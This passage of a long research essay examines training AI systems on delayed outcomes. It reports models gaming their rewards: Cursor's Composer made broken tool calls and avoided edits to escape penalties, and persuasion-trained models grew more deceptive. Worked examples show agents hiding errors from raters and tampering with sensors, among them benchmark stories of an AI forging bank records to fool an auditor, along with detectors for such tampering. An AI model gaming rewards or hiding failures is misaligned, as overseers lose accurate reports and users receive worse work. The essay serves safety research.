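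The trade-off is less consistent than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The method with the larger sales gain increased deception by only 5.7%. The abstract's election figures also come from two different models. The 14.0% rise amounts to roughly 27 misleading pitches instead of 23, and GPT-4o's three checks of the original model's pitches found deception rates of 1.8%, 2.5% and 2.5%, which vary by more than the supposed effect. The rise in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, from about 17 posts to 49, is much more convincing.

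El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by characteristics such as age, income and education. Persuasion still improved, and populism and sales misrepresentation still increased on average. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. The results suggest that rewarding persuasion can make a model more misleading, but that how often it does so depends on the model, the audience and the kind of message.

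El and Zou also showed pairs of product descriptions to real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%). Neither these participants nor the simulated audience found out whether the descriptions were accurate. El and Zou note that real users could draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrications, which might reduce the problem.

Companies already train models on consequences such as clicks on ads. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025) describes a model that Meta trained to rewrite advertisements. The researchers compared past ads that differed only in their text to learn which wording attracted more clicks, then rewarded the model accordingly. In a 10-week trial with about 35,000 advertisers, those given the new model got a click-through rate 6.7% higher than those given a model trained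 to imitate good ads. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a similar objective, which is to achieve a higher click-through rate than human-written ads.

Jiang and colleagues measured real behaviour, in the form of clicks, on a scale that no simulation can match. But they chose clicks as a proxy for purchases, which were too rare to give a clear signal. The trial's main measures were clicks, views and the number of ads that advertisers created, none of which shows whether the people who clicked got what the ad had promised.

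### Learning from what users do next

Chatbots and coding assistants can also learn from how people respond to them in everyday use, through signals that range from instant approval to something closer to a consequence. Han, Chen and colleagues trained a version of Meta's chatbot partly on the heart reactions that users add to its replies (*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, 2025). They chose hearts because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. In a live test, the version that put the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them, but its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. Strong optimisation for hearts also produced repetitive endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!". Users often give hearts at the end of a friendly conversation, so a model can get more of them by imitating a fond goodbye.

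RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a system that rewards a code suggestion if the programmer accepts it within 10 seconds, so the reward still reflects a first impression. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, uses later signals, such as whether an edit stays in the code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains how the company trains its coding model, Composer, on these signals and can release an updated version every five hours. Daily Dose of Data Science dates the account to March 2026.

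Jackson and colleagues report that edits were 2.28% more likely to persist and that users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. These improvements are modest, and the company reported them without margins of error. They are also weak evidence that the code itself got better, because the training rewarded this kind of behaviour, and a programmer may keep an edit for months only because nobody has noticed the bug in it.

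Composer learned two ways to exploit its reward. The model uses tools to do things like read files and run commands. Cursor's training process originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to avoid a penalty by making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. The rate of editing fell sharply until Cursor changed the reward.

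Both exploits resemble the dishwasher case. An assistant can avoid a bad outcome by doing the job well, or by preventing the outcome it would be judged on from occurring or being counted. A reward based on consequences therefore needs to account for work the assistant avoided and options it didn't mention.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with in live use, because real users are trying to get something done and will notice cheating. This is plausible for failures users can see, but Cursor found the problem with clarifying questions through its own monitoring, and users' reactions had been part of the reward that allowed the behaviour to develop.

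### Whose consequences?

The results suggest that "rewarding consequences" can mean rewarding outcomes for the person who asked for advice, such as getting a suitable television, or outcomes for whoever profits from the advice, such as a sale, a vote or a click. A sale, vote or click happens when the person makes a decision, usually before they know whether it was a good one, so from the buyer's side a sale is much like an immediate rating. An edit that a programmer keeps falls somewhere in between, because they have to keep working with the code but may not yet know what is wrong with it.

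In the used-car example, the cheerful answer always produces a sale, while the candid one does so only when the car is sound, which is 70% of the time. If the dealer earns 1 point per sale, the cheerful answer earns 1 point and the candid answer earns 0.7 on average. Waiting a year to calculate the reward doesn't change these scores, because the dealer's profit doesn't shrink when the gearbox fails.

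A refund could connect the two outcomes. Suppose the dealer loses a net 1 point on every car that comes back, and a share q of the buyers with faulty cars return them. The dealer now earns 0.7 + 0.3 × (1 − 2q) with the cheerful answer and still earns 0.7 with the candid one. The candid answer is better for the dealer only if more than half of the faulty cars come back.

Comparing Liang and colleagues with El and Zou can't prove that the choice of beneficiary caused their different results, because the tasks, models and training methods also differed. A cleaner experiment would train two assistants in the same simulated shop, rewarding one for sales and the other for sales minus the cost of returns.

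## Are later outcomes measured more reliably than first impressions?

A dealer's count of returned cars is better evidence of the cars' quality than a count of sales. But a buyer has to notice the fault and bring the car back, an employee has to log the return, and someone has to add up the returns and decide what they mean. Any reward for observed consequences depends on a similar chain of people and instruments. Waiting gives the consequences time to happen, but it doesn't make that chain more reliable.

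### From the event to the reward

Suppose developers reward an AI medical assistant if patients' high blood pressure has fallen below 140 a year later. Information about a patient's actual blood pressure reaches the reward through a sensor, a record, a summary and a judgement. Each step can fail because data is missing, someone makes an honest mistake, or someone interferes.

| Link | Omission | Error | Interference |
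|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor: a cuff at home | The patient skips readings on bad days | The cuff is too small and reads too high | The assistant advises repeating the measurement until the number looks good |
| Record: the clinic's file | Patients who leave the clinic have no final entry | A nurse types 128 instead of 182 | Staff write 138 when the reading was 142 |
| Summary: the share of patients below 140 | The calculation skips patients with no recent reading | A program counts some patients twice | A manager reclassifies difficult patients as exempt |
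| Judgement: whether the advice was good | The judge never hears about side effects | The judge credits the drug when the patient had lost weight | The assistant persuades the judge to excuse a bad result |

Small failure rates compound across the four links. If each link passes on a bad result correctly 95% of the time, and no later link corrects an earlier mistake, only about 81% of bad results (0.95⁴) are counted as bad in the reward.

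Measurement errors unrelated to the assistant's advice mostly add noise to the reward. Selective omissions are worse because the assistant can learn to exploit them. Suppose 60 of 100 patients have their blood pressure under control. If 20 of the other 40 leave the clinic and the calculation excludes them, the success rate rises to 60/80 = 75%, although nobody is healthier. An assistant could gain those 15 percentage points by annoying the patients it had failed to help until they left, without tampering with any sensor. A cut-off date can have a similar effect. A hospital assessed on deaths within 30 days of surgery scores better if a dying patient survives until day 31.

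Waiting longer to measure outcomes can leave more of them unrecorded. If 3% of the remaining patients lose contact with the clinic each month, 31% of the original group will have lost contact after a year.

### Judging from an incomplete log

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what a system learns when its rater sees only part of what happened. It distinguishes the true value of the system's behaviour from its apparent value, which is what a rater would estimate after guessing at the missing parts. Ordinary RLHF trains the system to maximise apparent value.

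The rater overestimates a sequence of events if its apparent value is higher than its true value, and underestimates it if the reverse holds. Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two ways in which a system's behaviour can be worse than the best available behaviour:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the system increases the average overestimate and looks better to the rater as a result.
- **Overjustification:** the system reduces the average underestimate, but its true value falls. It pays a real cost to avoid looking worse than it is.

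In one of their examples, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics chips. The rater sees only a log. Installing only the drivers is worth 1 point, installing CUDA successfully brings the total to 11, and a failed attempt brings it to −4. The agent can also suppress error messages. A hidden failure is worth −5, because the user would prefer to know about it.

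Suppose the installation succeeds half the time. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the rater thinks it equally likely that the agent stopped early or hid a failure. The rater therefore values such a log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2.

| Behaviour | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Try to install CUDA and show any errors | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try to install CUDA and hide any errors | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3 | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5 |

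Training selects the agent that hides errors, which is called deceptive inflation. The rater is already fairly suspicious, but the honest agent would look better only if the rater put the chance of a hidden failure above 5/6.

A more suspicious rater can cause overjustification instead. Suppose the installation succeeds only 10% of the time and the rater is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure. Stopping after the drivers is the best choice, worth 1 point. But the rater now estimates that a silent log is worth −4.4, so training selects an agent that tries to install CUDA with errors visible. That attempt is worth only −2.5, but it proves that the agent isn't hiding anything.

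Lang and colleagues prove that if the same events always produce the same evidence, and the behaviour that looks best differs from the behaviour that is best, the selected behaviour must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes that the rater doesn't adjust perfectly for how the agent behaves. An ideal reasoner who knew exactly when the agent hid errors would correctly interpret the absence of visible errors, so the average apparent value would equal the average true value.

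They also tried including the rater's limited view in the training model. In small simulations, this recovered the best behaviour in three of four settings. It failed in the 50% example because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent switched off error messages, so the feedback couldn't show which behaviour the rater preferred.

The proof holds whether the rater reads the log immediately or a year later. Waiting until the user tries to run a program that needs CUDA, however, would reveal the failure. Lang and colleagues also leave out a harder problem, in which the system reports its own results, such as an AI that manages someone's savings and assures them that the balance is growing.

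### The diamond in the vault

New observations don't help if the system can fake them too. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) consider a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planning program that looks for actions that lead to good-looking footage. In their best-known example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. Some plans keep the diamond safe, while others let a thief take it and make the cameras show a diamond anyway. If both kinds of plan produce the same footage, they get the same reward when it is based on that footage, even if people review the footage years later.

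The predictor may still represent the difference internally, since it has to work out what each plan does to the diamond and to the cameras. Christiano and colleagues ask how to train a model to report that knowledge. This is difficult because people label the training examples using the footage. A model that reports what a person watching the footage would believe can score as well as one that answers truthfully, because their answers differ only in cases that the people have misunderstood.

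*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four datasets for testing whether a detector can find cases where measurements falsely indicate success. Each dataset has a trusted set, where the measurements are correct, and an untrusted set, where every measurement can be positive even though the desired outcome didn't happen. The detector has to separate real successes from fake ones without seeing any labelled fakes.

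The simplest dataset contains short Python programs in which a "robber" may remove a diamond from a simulated vault. Three measurements check for the diamond's shine, hardness and name, and other code can fake each of them. Another dataset contains stories, written by GPT-4, about an AI with a profit target. An auditor checks the bank's website, telephones the bank and analyses the transactions. In one story, the AI has two months to make $5 billion and plans a counterfeit bank website, a deceptive email to the auditor and forged transaction records. The remaining datasets cover edited texts and programs that pass their tests but may still be wrong.

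One of the more successful techniques relied on botched tampering. If two cameras disagree, someone may have hacked only one of them. The researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to recognise examples with inconsistent measurements, then used it to look for similar activity in examples where all the measurements agreed. This worked best on the profit stories, though far from perfectly, and beat simple methods on the edited texts. No technique beat the simplest methods on program correctness. Several beat them on the vault programs, but the paper is inconsistent about whether their results came close to those of a detector trained on the true answers.

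These tests were easier than the real problem because no system was learning to evade the detectors. They also provide little evidence about long delays. Roger and colleagues expect that overseers would usually have to judge an action within about a week, so they propose measuring only its short-term consequences.

Roger and colleagues drew on the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), which discusses how to tell whether a model predicts that a diamond will really stay in the vault or only appear to. Research since the benchmarks has mostly studied related problems, such as whether unusual internal activity can reveal when a model reaches a familiar output in an unfamiliar way. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) reports good results on some tasks but no detector that worked across all models and tasks. EleutherAI, a research group, found that performance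 on tasks other than arithmetic was much worse when it replaced one language model with another trained the same way.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tests whether examples known to be safe can account for a model's behaviour on a new input. For language models, its detector scored at least 0.98 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the method worked even when attackers had disguised the model's internal activity. But the researchers were mainly looking for backdoors, hidden behaviours that someone deliberately trained into a model. *MechELK* (2026) reports finding correct internal knowledge in 78.3% of cases where a language model's answer was wrong or evasive. That is closer to the original hope of recovering what the model knows, but it was tested on answers to questions, not on tampered sensors. Neither result shows that a detector could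 catch forged outcomes from a system trained to get past it.

### Why a long wait can still help

The best argument for delaying evaluation is that real events leave traces in many places, so there are more chances to detect a falsehood over time, even if no single check is perfect. A salesman who lies about a gearbox only has to fool one buyer on the afternoon of the sale, but to keep the lie going for a year, he also has to fool the mechanic, the breakdown service and anyone who considers buying the car second-hand.

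Suppose a hidden fault has a 10% chance of being discovered each month. The chance that it stays hidden for a year is 0.9¹² ≈ 28%, so the chance that someone finds it within the year is 72%. If concealment cuts the monthly chance to 1%, the fault stays hidden for the year with probability 0.99¹² ≈ 89%, and the chance that someone finds it falls to 11%. Reaching a 72% chance of discovery would then take about ten and a half years.

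Now suppose that three independent traces can each reveal the fault with a 10% chance per month.

| What the concealment affects | Chance of discovery within a year |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 − 0.9³⁶ = 98% |
| One trace, reduced to 1% a month | 1 − 0.9²⁴ × 0.99¹² = 93% |
| All three, each reduced to 1% a month | 1 − 0.99³⁶ = 30% |

Hiding one of several traces does little to prevent discovery, but only if the traces are independent. It is easy to count the same trace several times. The bank's website, telephone staff and transaction reports may all use the same database. If they do, someone who alters that database falsifies all three, and the chance of discovery returns to 11%.

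A year without complaints can also give false reassurance. In the used-car example, 30% of cars had a hidden fault. If faults normally come to light at 10% a month and none has appeared after a year, the chance that the car is faulty falls to 11%. If someone is concealing faults, it falls only to 28%. A judge who doesn't know about the concealment will still put the chance at 11%, which is far too low.

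Designers could try to make independent traces harder to fake. A forum comment titled *A. Harden sensors so that tampering is harder than the intended task* recommends using many redundant sensors and having people try to defeat them. It also suggests attaching a security tag with a secret key to the diamond. The monitoring system would continually check the tag through a laser and the camera. A picture of the diamond would fail this check because forging the signal requires the key.

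*Some Hacky ELK Ideas* proposes leaving some sensors out of the planner's objective. The planner then has no reason to fake their readings if doing so takes resources it could use for its objective. This protection lasts only as long as the readings stay out of the reward, and a thief who wants to fool the owner could still blind every sensor. Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* offers counterexamples to the hope that extra sensors or experiments would expose tampering. Extra sensors therefore make deception require more resources, but they can't guarantee that every deception leaves a trace people will find.

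### How people have manipulated outcome statistics

Some hospitals and schools have concealed poor results for a time before being found out. The US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for former members of the armed forces, considered waiting times when deciding managers' awards and pay rises. In May 2014, its inspector general published an interim report on the hospital system in Phoenix, Arizona. For a sample of 226 patients, the hospital had reported an average wait of 24 days for a first primary care appointment, but the inspectors calculated 115 days. They also found about 1,700 patients who were waiting for appointments but weren't on the official waiting list.

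Staff had left some patients out of the hospital's statistics, so no one could find those patients by checking the figures. Sam Foote, a doctor who had retired from the Phoenix system, made the allegations public, and the inspectors then reconstructed individual patients' waits. Another year of official figures would have come from the same scheduling system and wouldn't have revealed the missing patients.

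In Chicago's schools, later test scores helped reveal cheating on earlier tests. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Jacob and Levitt estimated that teachers or administrators cheated seriously on standardised tests in at least 4 to 5% of elementary school classrooms each year. They looked for suspicious strings of identical answers, and for classes whose scores jumped one year and failed to hold up the next. Pupils usually had a different teacher by then, so whoever had altered the first set of answers no longer controlled the second.

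The school system retested some of the classes in 2002 and did not let teachers handle the answer sheets. Average scores in the classes suspected of cheating fell by more than a full grade level, while comparison classes showed no drop nearly as large. The retest was informative because teachers no longer controlled the answer sheets.

In 2011, state investigators reported finding cheating in 44 of the 56 Atlanta schools they examined, and named 178 educators. They traced misconduct as far back as 2001, so years of annual test results had not stopped it. The *Atlanta Journal-Constitution* had drawn attention to improbable score gains. The state also found evidence on the answer sheets by looking for classes where unusually many wrong answers had been erased and changed to right ones. The reported scores did not record those erasures.

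### Good results from bad decisions

Even an accurate measurement of the outcome can give the wrong idea of how good the decision was. In the used-car example, the candid answer is better on average, but the cheerful answer scores 1 point higher in the 70% of cases where the car is sound. It scores 9 points lower in the rest.

More cases make luck less important. After five cars, the cheerful answer is still ahead only if all five were sound, which has a 17% chance (0.7⁵). After nine cars, the chance is 4%. But a rare disaster can take many more cases to appear. If a shortcut saves a little money each time and causes a disaster once in 500 uses, 100 uses have an 82% chance of passing without one.

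People who judge decisions often don't allow enough for luck. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports five experiments in which students judged other people's decisions about medical treatments and gambles. In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and extend his life expectancy by five years, but 8% of patients died from it. His doctor decided to operate. In some versions the operation succeeded, and in others the man died.

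The participants knew the risks, so the result gave them no new information about whether the doctor had chosen well. They still tended to rate decisions as better when the outcome was good. When asked, most thought they shouldn't consider outcomes, but their ratings showed the same bias. The experiments are useful because they largely removed a good reason for judging decisions by their results, which is that in everyday life a bad result may suggest that the person ignored a warning.

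For a system that makes thousands of similar decisions, outcome bias may matter little, because good decisions still produce better results on average. It matters much more for decisions that are rare or have unusual consequences. Outcome bias also gives the system a reason to control which results people see. Lang and colleagues show in a mathematical example that training on partial observations can favour a system that hides bad luck and accepts a loss to reveal good luck.

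A judge can try to correct for luck by asking whether the decision was sensible given what the system knew at the time. But this requires an account of what the system knew and why it acted, and a persuasive account can raise the rating just as it could before the outcome was known.

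## Can a system learn from rewards that arrive months later?

Suppose an AI system does the buying for a shop and is trained on the shop's quarterly profit. Even a perfectly accurate profit figure doesn't show which of the hundreds of decisions the system made in those three months helped. Working that out is called credit assignment. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) describes it as learning how much an action influences an outcome from a limited amount of experience. The survey notes that feedback on most real decisions is late and noisy, and gives little information about causes.

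### One reward for every action

The simplest learning rule is REINFORCE, which *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) sets out in full. If the only reward, R, comes at the end of an episode with T actions, the rule changes the model by:

update = R × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T)

Here g₁ is the change to the model that would make its first action more likely in the same situation, g₂ is the same for the second action, and so on. In practice, the training process first subtracts a baseline from R, such as the average profit. A good quarter then makes every decision made during it more likely, including the bad ones, and a poor quarter makes every decision made during it less likely.

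These errors eventually cancel out, because a good decision turns up slightly more often in good quarters, but this can take a great many quarters. Suppose each of 100 decisions independently adds $1 to profit or subtracts $1, with equal probability. Getting the first decision right instead of wrong raises profit by $2, but the other 99 make the total vary with a standard deviation of about $10. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) explain in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* that this problem gets worse as episodes get longer, because the effect of one action is mixed up with the effects of those before and after it.

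A common improvement to REINFORCE is to credit each action only with the rewards that come after it. *Sample Efficient Policy Gradient Methods with Recursive Variance Reduction* (2019) cites proofs that the variance of REINFORCE grows polynomially with the length of the episode, and that this change removes the dependence. The change doesn't help when the only reward comes at the end of the episode, because every action is still credited with that reward.

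### How many quarters would it take?

A standard formula for comparing two averages gives a sense of the scale. To detect a difference δ between two options, when results vary with standard deviation σ, the number of trials needed for each option is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ / δ)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If quarterly profit varies by 20% and one choice raises it by 1%, n is about 6,300. The 20% figure applies throughout the table.

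| Effect on profit | Quarters per option | Time for one shop to try both options | Time for 1,000 independent shops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6,300 | 3,100 years | 13 quarters |
| 2% | 1,600 | 780 years | 4 quarters |
| 5% | 250 | 130 years | 1 quarter |
| 10% | 63 | 31 years | 1 quarter |

Many weak hints can add up to a useful change during training, even if the evidence on each choice wouldn't pass a significance test. But the formula shows how little information each quarter provides. Late rewards can teach a system to avoid large mistakes, but it needs a huge number of cases to learn small improvements.

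Running trials in parallel saves time only if the cases are independent. If the shops belong to chains of 100, every shop in a chain has to use the same option, and results within a chain have a correlation of 0.05, the trial needs about 37,000 shops per option instead of 6,300. A large platform can work on this scale, as Meta did when it tested AI-written advertisements with about 35,000 advertisers. A company choosing its long-term strategy or a doctor treating a rare disease can't.

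The length of the wait matters less than what happens during it. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) isolated part of the problem with a toy task in which a model labelled handwritten digits. Each label earned an immediate reward, but the learning algorithm also credited that reward to earlier, unrelated labels. The researchers varied how far back this credit reached, up to a "horizon length" of 256 steps. Longer horizons increased the amount of training needed, but mostly by a constant factor, without much effect on how quickly performance improved with scale. This is mildly encouraging because it suggests that more data can overcome a long horizon, though collecting that data in the real world might take centuries.

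### Predicting the result along the way

The oldest remedy is to learn a value function, V, which predicts the total future reward from the current situation. The training process can then judge an action by whether it improved the prediction:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here, s is the situation before the action, s′ is the situation after it, r is any immediate reward, and γ is the discount factor. If the profit predicted by V falls from $10,000 to $9,400 after the buyer sends a restaurant an incomplete delivery, the delivery gets a score of about −$600 the same day. Learning from such differences between successive predictions is called temporal-difference learning.

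A good prediction also makes a better baseline than average profit. If the prediction explains 81% of the variation between quarters, the number of trials in the 1% example falls from 6,300 to about 1,200.

But V must first be learned from finished quarters, and the description of the situation must include whatever affects later profit. If the records don't show that a customer is annoyed, V's prediction won't account for it. Schulman and colleagues use a setting, λ, to control how much the estimate relies on V. At λ = 0, the estimate uses only the next reward and prediction, so it has low variance but is biased if V is wrong. At λ = 1, it uses all the later rewards, so errors in V cause no bias, but the variance is high. They consider bias the more serious problem, since more data can reduce the variance but won't necessarily correct the bias.

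A long delay makes it harder to learn either from temporal-difference updates or by waiting for full results. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proves that the number of temporal-difference updates needed to correct a bias grows exponentially with the number of steps of delay. Waiting for full results avoids that bias but requires averaging over every way the future could go.

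### Working backwards from the result

RUDDER therefore treats the problem as recognising patterns in completed episodes. A neural network reads an episode from start to finish, predicting the final total at each step, and each action's new reward is the change in that prediction. Suppose the network predicts a profit of $10,000 until day 20, when an incomplete delivery lowers the prediction to $7,000, and the quarter ends with $7,000. The delivery gets −$3,000, and the uneventful days after it get nothing. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that redistributing rewards this way doesn't change which strategy is best, provided the new rewards add up to the original total.

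On artificial tasks with delayed rewards, RUDDER learned exponentially faster than standard temporal-difference methods. It also improved scores on Atari video games, especially those with delayed rewards. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes several later variants, including some that spread the total reward evenly across all actions and others that learn a reward for each step so that the rewards add up to the total.

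RUDDER needs enough finished episodes to learn which events matter. Its network can also give credit to the wrong step. For example, if the bank balance on the last day predicts profit perfectly, the network could assign the penalty to the last day instead of to the delivery that caused the loss.

Hindsight credit assignment asks how much more likely an action looks once the result is known. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, give one version as:

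credit = (1 − π / h) × final return

Here π is the probability that the system takes the action in a given situation, and h is the probability that it took the action given how the episode ended. Suppose that in a certain situation the buyer orders extra stock on 20% of mornings overall, but on 30% of mornings in quarters that ended with a profit of $12,000. The extra order gets (1 − 0.2/0.3) × $12,000 = $4,000 of credit. If both percentages are 20%, the order gets no credit, so irrelevant actions stop adding noise.

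The difficulty is estimating h, and *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lists learning it from limited data as an open question. With only ten comparable quarters and one such morning in each, the estimate of 30% would have a standard error of about 14 percentage points, too large to distinguish it from 20%. These methods help most when a decision recurs, because they can combine evidence from many similar mornings, which is impossible for a decision that a company makes only once.

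### Long episodes with language models

The problem is larger for language models. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on the subject and reports that agents using tools typically take 10 to more than 100 turns per task. In one set-up for fixing software, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. GRPO, a popular training method, compares several attempts at the same task and gives every token in an attempt the same score. If an agent fails because of one bad tool call on turn 3, dozens of sensible actions after it receive the same penalty.

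*GraphHCA* (2026) compares three newer approaches:

- **GiGPO** looks for points where several attempts reached the same state, then compares how they ended.
- **GraphGPO** combines the attempts into a map of states and scores each step by how far it shortens the route to success.
- **HCAPO** uses the language model itself to estimate hindsight probabilities, by running it again with the outcome included.

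GiGPO and GraphGPO work best when separate attempts pass through identical states, as they might on a shopping website, but two companies rarely go through identical quarters. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) introduces HCAPO, which doesn't require identical states but depends on how well the model can identify what caused the outcome. In this literature, "long horizon" usually refers to the number of turns rather than to months of elapsed time.

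Zhang also shows that a log can be useless for credit assignment no matter how long it is. Suppose an agent offers a discount only to angry customers, the log doesn't record who was angry, and every customer stays. In one world, the angry customers would have left without the discount, and the calm ones would have stayed either way. In another, the angry customers would have stayed anyway, and a discount would have made the calm ones suspicious enough to leave. Both worlds produce the same log, but if half the customers are angry, giving everyone a discount instead of no one would raise the share who stay by 50 percentage points in the first world and lower it by 50 in the second.

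Offering some discounts at random would reveal the difference. A cleaner solution is to restore the exact state before the decision, try each action from there, and let events continue under the same rules. Zhang proves that the average difference in outcomes between these paired runs is an unbiased estimate of the action's effect under those rules. Replaying the text of a conversation isn't enough, because it doesn't restore the state of the world outside the conversation.

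### Ninety days in a produce business

A simulator can restore the world to an earlier state. SMB Bench uses a simulator to test whether current models cope with delayed consequences. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) had each model act as the buyer for a fruit and vegetable wholesaler for 90 simulated days. Every morning, the model started a new conversation with access to its own notes, the company's records and suppliers' offers. It ordered stock and decided whether to cover any shortfall with emergency purchases, which cost about 2.5 times the wholesale price.

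Several effects of these choices appear late or not at all. When shelves are empty, the sales records don't show what people would have bought. In some quarters, restaurants order less after incomplete deliveries, and three weeks of deliveries that are 10% short can reduce their orders by two thirds. In other quarters, the cheapest supplier becomes unreliable after day 21.

The 18 tasks covered six businesses, each under three conditions. Each of 16 models attempted every task three times, producing 859 valid runs. The baseline was a fixed rule that orders based on recent sales and keeps no notes.

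| Buyer | Average profit per quarter |
|---|---|
| Program with perfect knowledge of the future | $16,923 |
| Program following expert practices | $10,795 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $7,749 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $7,703 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $7,275 |
| Fixed buying rule | $6,412 |
| GPT-6 Luna (lowest of the 16 models) | −$8,667 |

Only the three models in the table beat the fixed rule on average, and none beat it reliably in every run.

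The researchers also checked whether nine of the models understood why orders were falling. The models linked the decline to their own shortfalls in 69 (21.4%) of the 323 quarters where customers reacted to incomplete deliveries. They both made that link and extended protection to every customer within three mornings in only 12 quarters (3.7%). On day 33 of one run, Claude Opus 5.5 blamed outside demand, and it didn't turn on protection until day 71.

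The 3.7% figure makes the models look somewhat worse than they were, because it excludes protection they had set up from the start. Gemini 4 Argon was already protecting all of its customers by day 14, and GPT-6 Astra nearly all. But other evidence points to the same gap between noticing a problem and acting on it. In 107 of the 136 cases where a model wrote down a demand forecast, it stocked less than 60% of the forecast amount. Replaying some episodes with extra orders that the models had recommended in their notes but often hadn't placed improved results by 1.3 to 2.7% of sales.

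Bansal and colleagues then used late rewards to train an open model, Qwen3.8-27B. They took saved mornings between days 60 and 85 of other models' runs and had Qwen finish the quarter four times from each one. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if it made more profit than the original run, and 0 otherwise. All four attempts faced the same later chance events, which removed much of the noise that makes real quarters hard to compare. Even so, the model learned nothing from half of the 16 groups of four, because every attempt in those groups received the same reward.

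The researchers tested the model on a business it hadn't seen, for 12 quarters before training and 12 after. It still lost money after training, but the average loss fell from $5,984 to $4,495. This improvement of $1,489 had a standard error of $1,133, which gives a rough 95% interval from $730 worse to $3,700 better. The number of quarters with losses above $10,000 fell from three to one. The model's behaviour changed more clearly than its profit did. It reversed its decisions to protect customers 1.0 times per quarter after training, compared with 5.8 before.

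The choice of reward also affected how many continuations finished. When the reward was 0 or 1, 94% finished, compared with 69% when it was profit in dollars. With the dollar reward, a continuation that crashed counted as a loss of about $65,000, which made the other three look excellent by comparison, even when they trailed the original run by more than $3,000.

Training covered only the last 5 to 30 days of a simulated quarter, so the experiment provides little evidence about rewards that arrive after several months. It also depended on restarting the simulation from the same morning four times. A real wholesaler can't go back and see whether a different delivery would have kept a restaurant that left.

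### Feedback on a superseded model

Developers may have replaced a model by the time its results arrive. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in 2026 that the leading model stayed in the lead for a median of about seven weeks. At that pace, a new model would take the lead three or four times during a six-month wait. This is only a rough guide to how quickly feedback goes out of date, because a company may keep using its model after a competitor overtakes it. At Cursor's fastest pace of one new version every five hours, feedback that takes six months could arrive more than 800 versions late.

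The standard correction weights each old action by how much more or less likely the new model is to take it. The weights multiply over an episode, so small differences compound. If the new model is 10% more likely to take each of 100 actions, the episode's weight is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or nearly 14,000. A few old episodes then dominate the estimate. Training methods often cap the weights, which makes the estimate less noisy but introduces bias.

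A new model can still learn about the world from old outcomes. If customers left after incomplete deliveries last year, others will probably do the same, whichever model runs the business. The new model can learn less from those outcomes about its own mistakes.

Bansal and colleagues found that old records worked better as starting points for a model's own decisions than as examples to copy. They trained an earlier Qwen model to copy 65,235 tool calls from profitable runs by stronger models, but it failed to finish 17 of 24 test continuations, often because it wrote tool calls incorrectly, and it never beat the original run. The later Qwen model did better by starting from points in the records, making its own decisions and seeing the results. This approach requires a simulator, because a new model can't go back and try again with the original customers.

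### How much do models already know?

The calculations above assume a system that starts with no knowledge, but a language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about business, medicine and human behaviour. It doesn't need thousands of quarterly results to learn that unreliable suppliers lose customers. Optimists can therefore argue that training needs only enough outcomes to make a model use what it has already learned.

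Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for both sides in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. They trained models either to produce a particular film quotation or to solve one competition maths problem, and rewarded only complete success.

| Model and task | Success before training | Success after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, quotation | 3.5% | 99.9% |
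| Qwen3-1.7B, quotation | 0.5% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B, quotation | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, quotation | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, maths problem | 3.9% | 10.2% |

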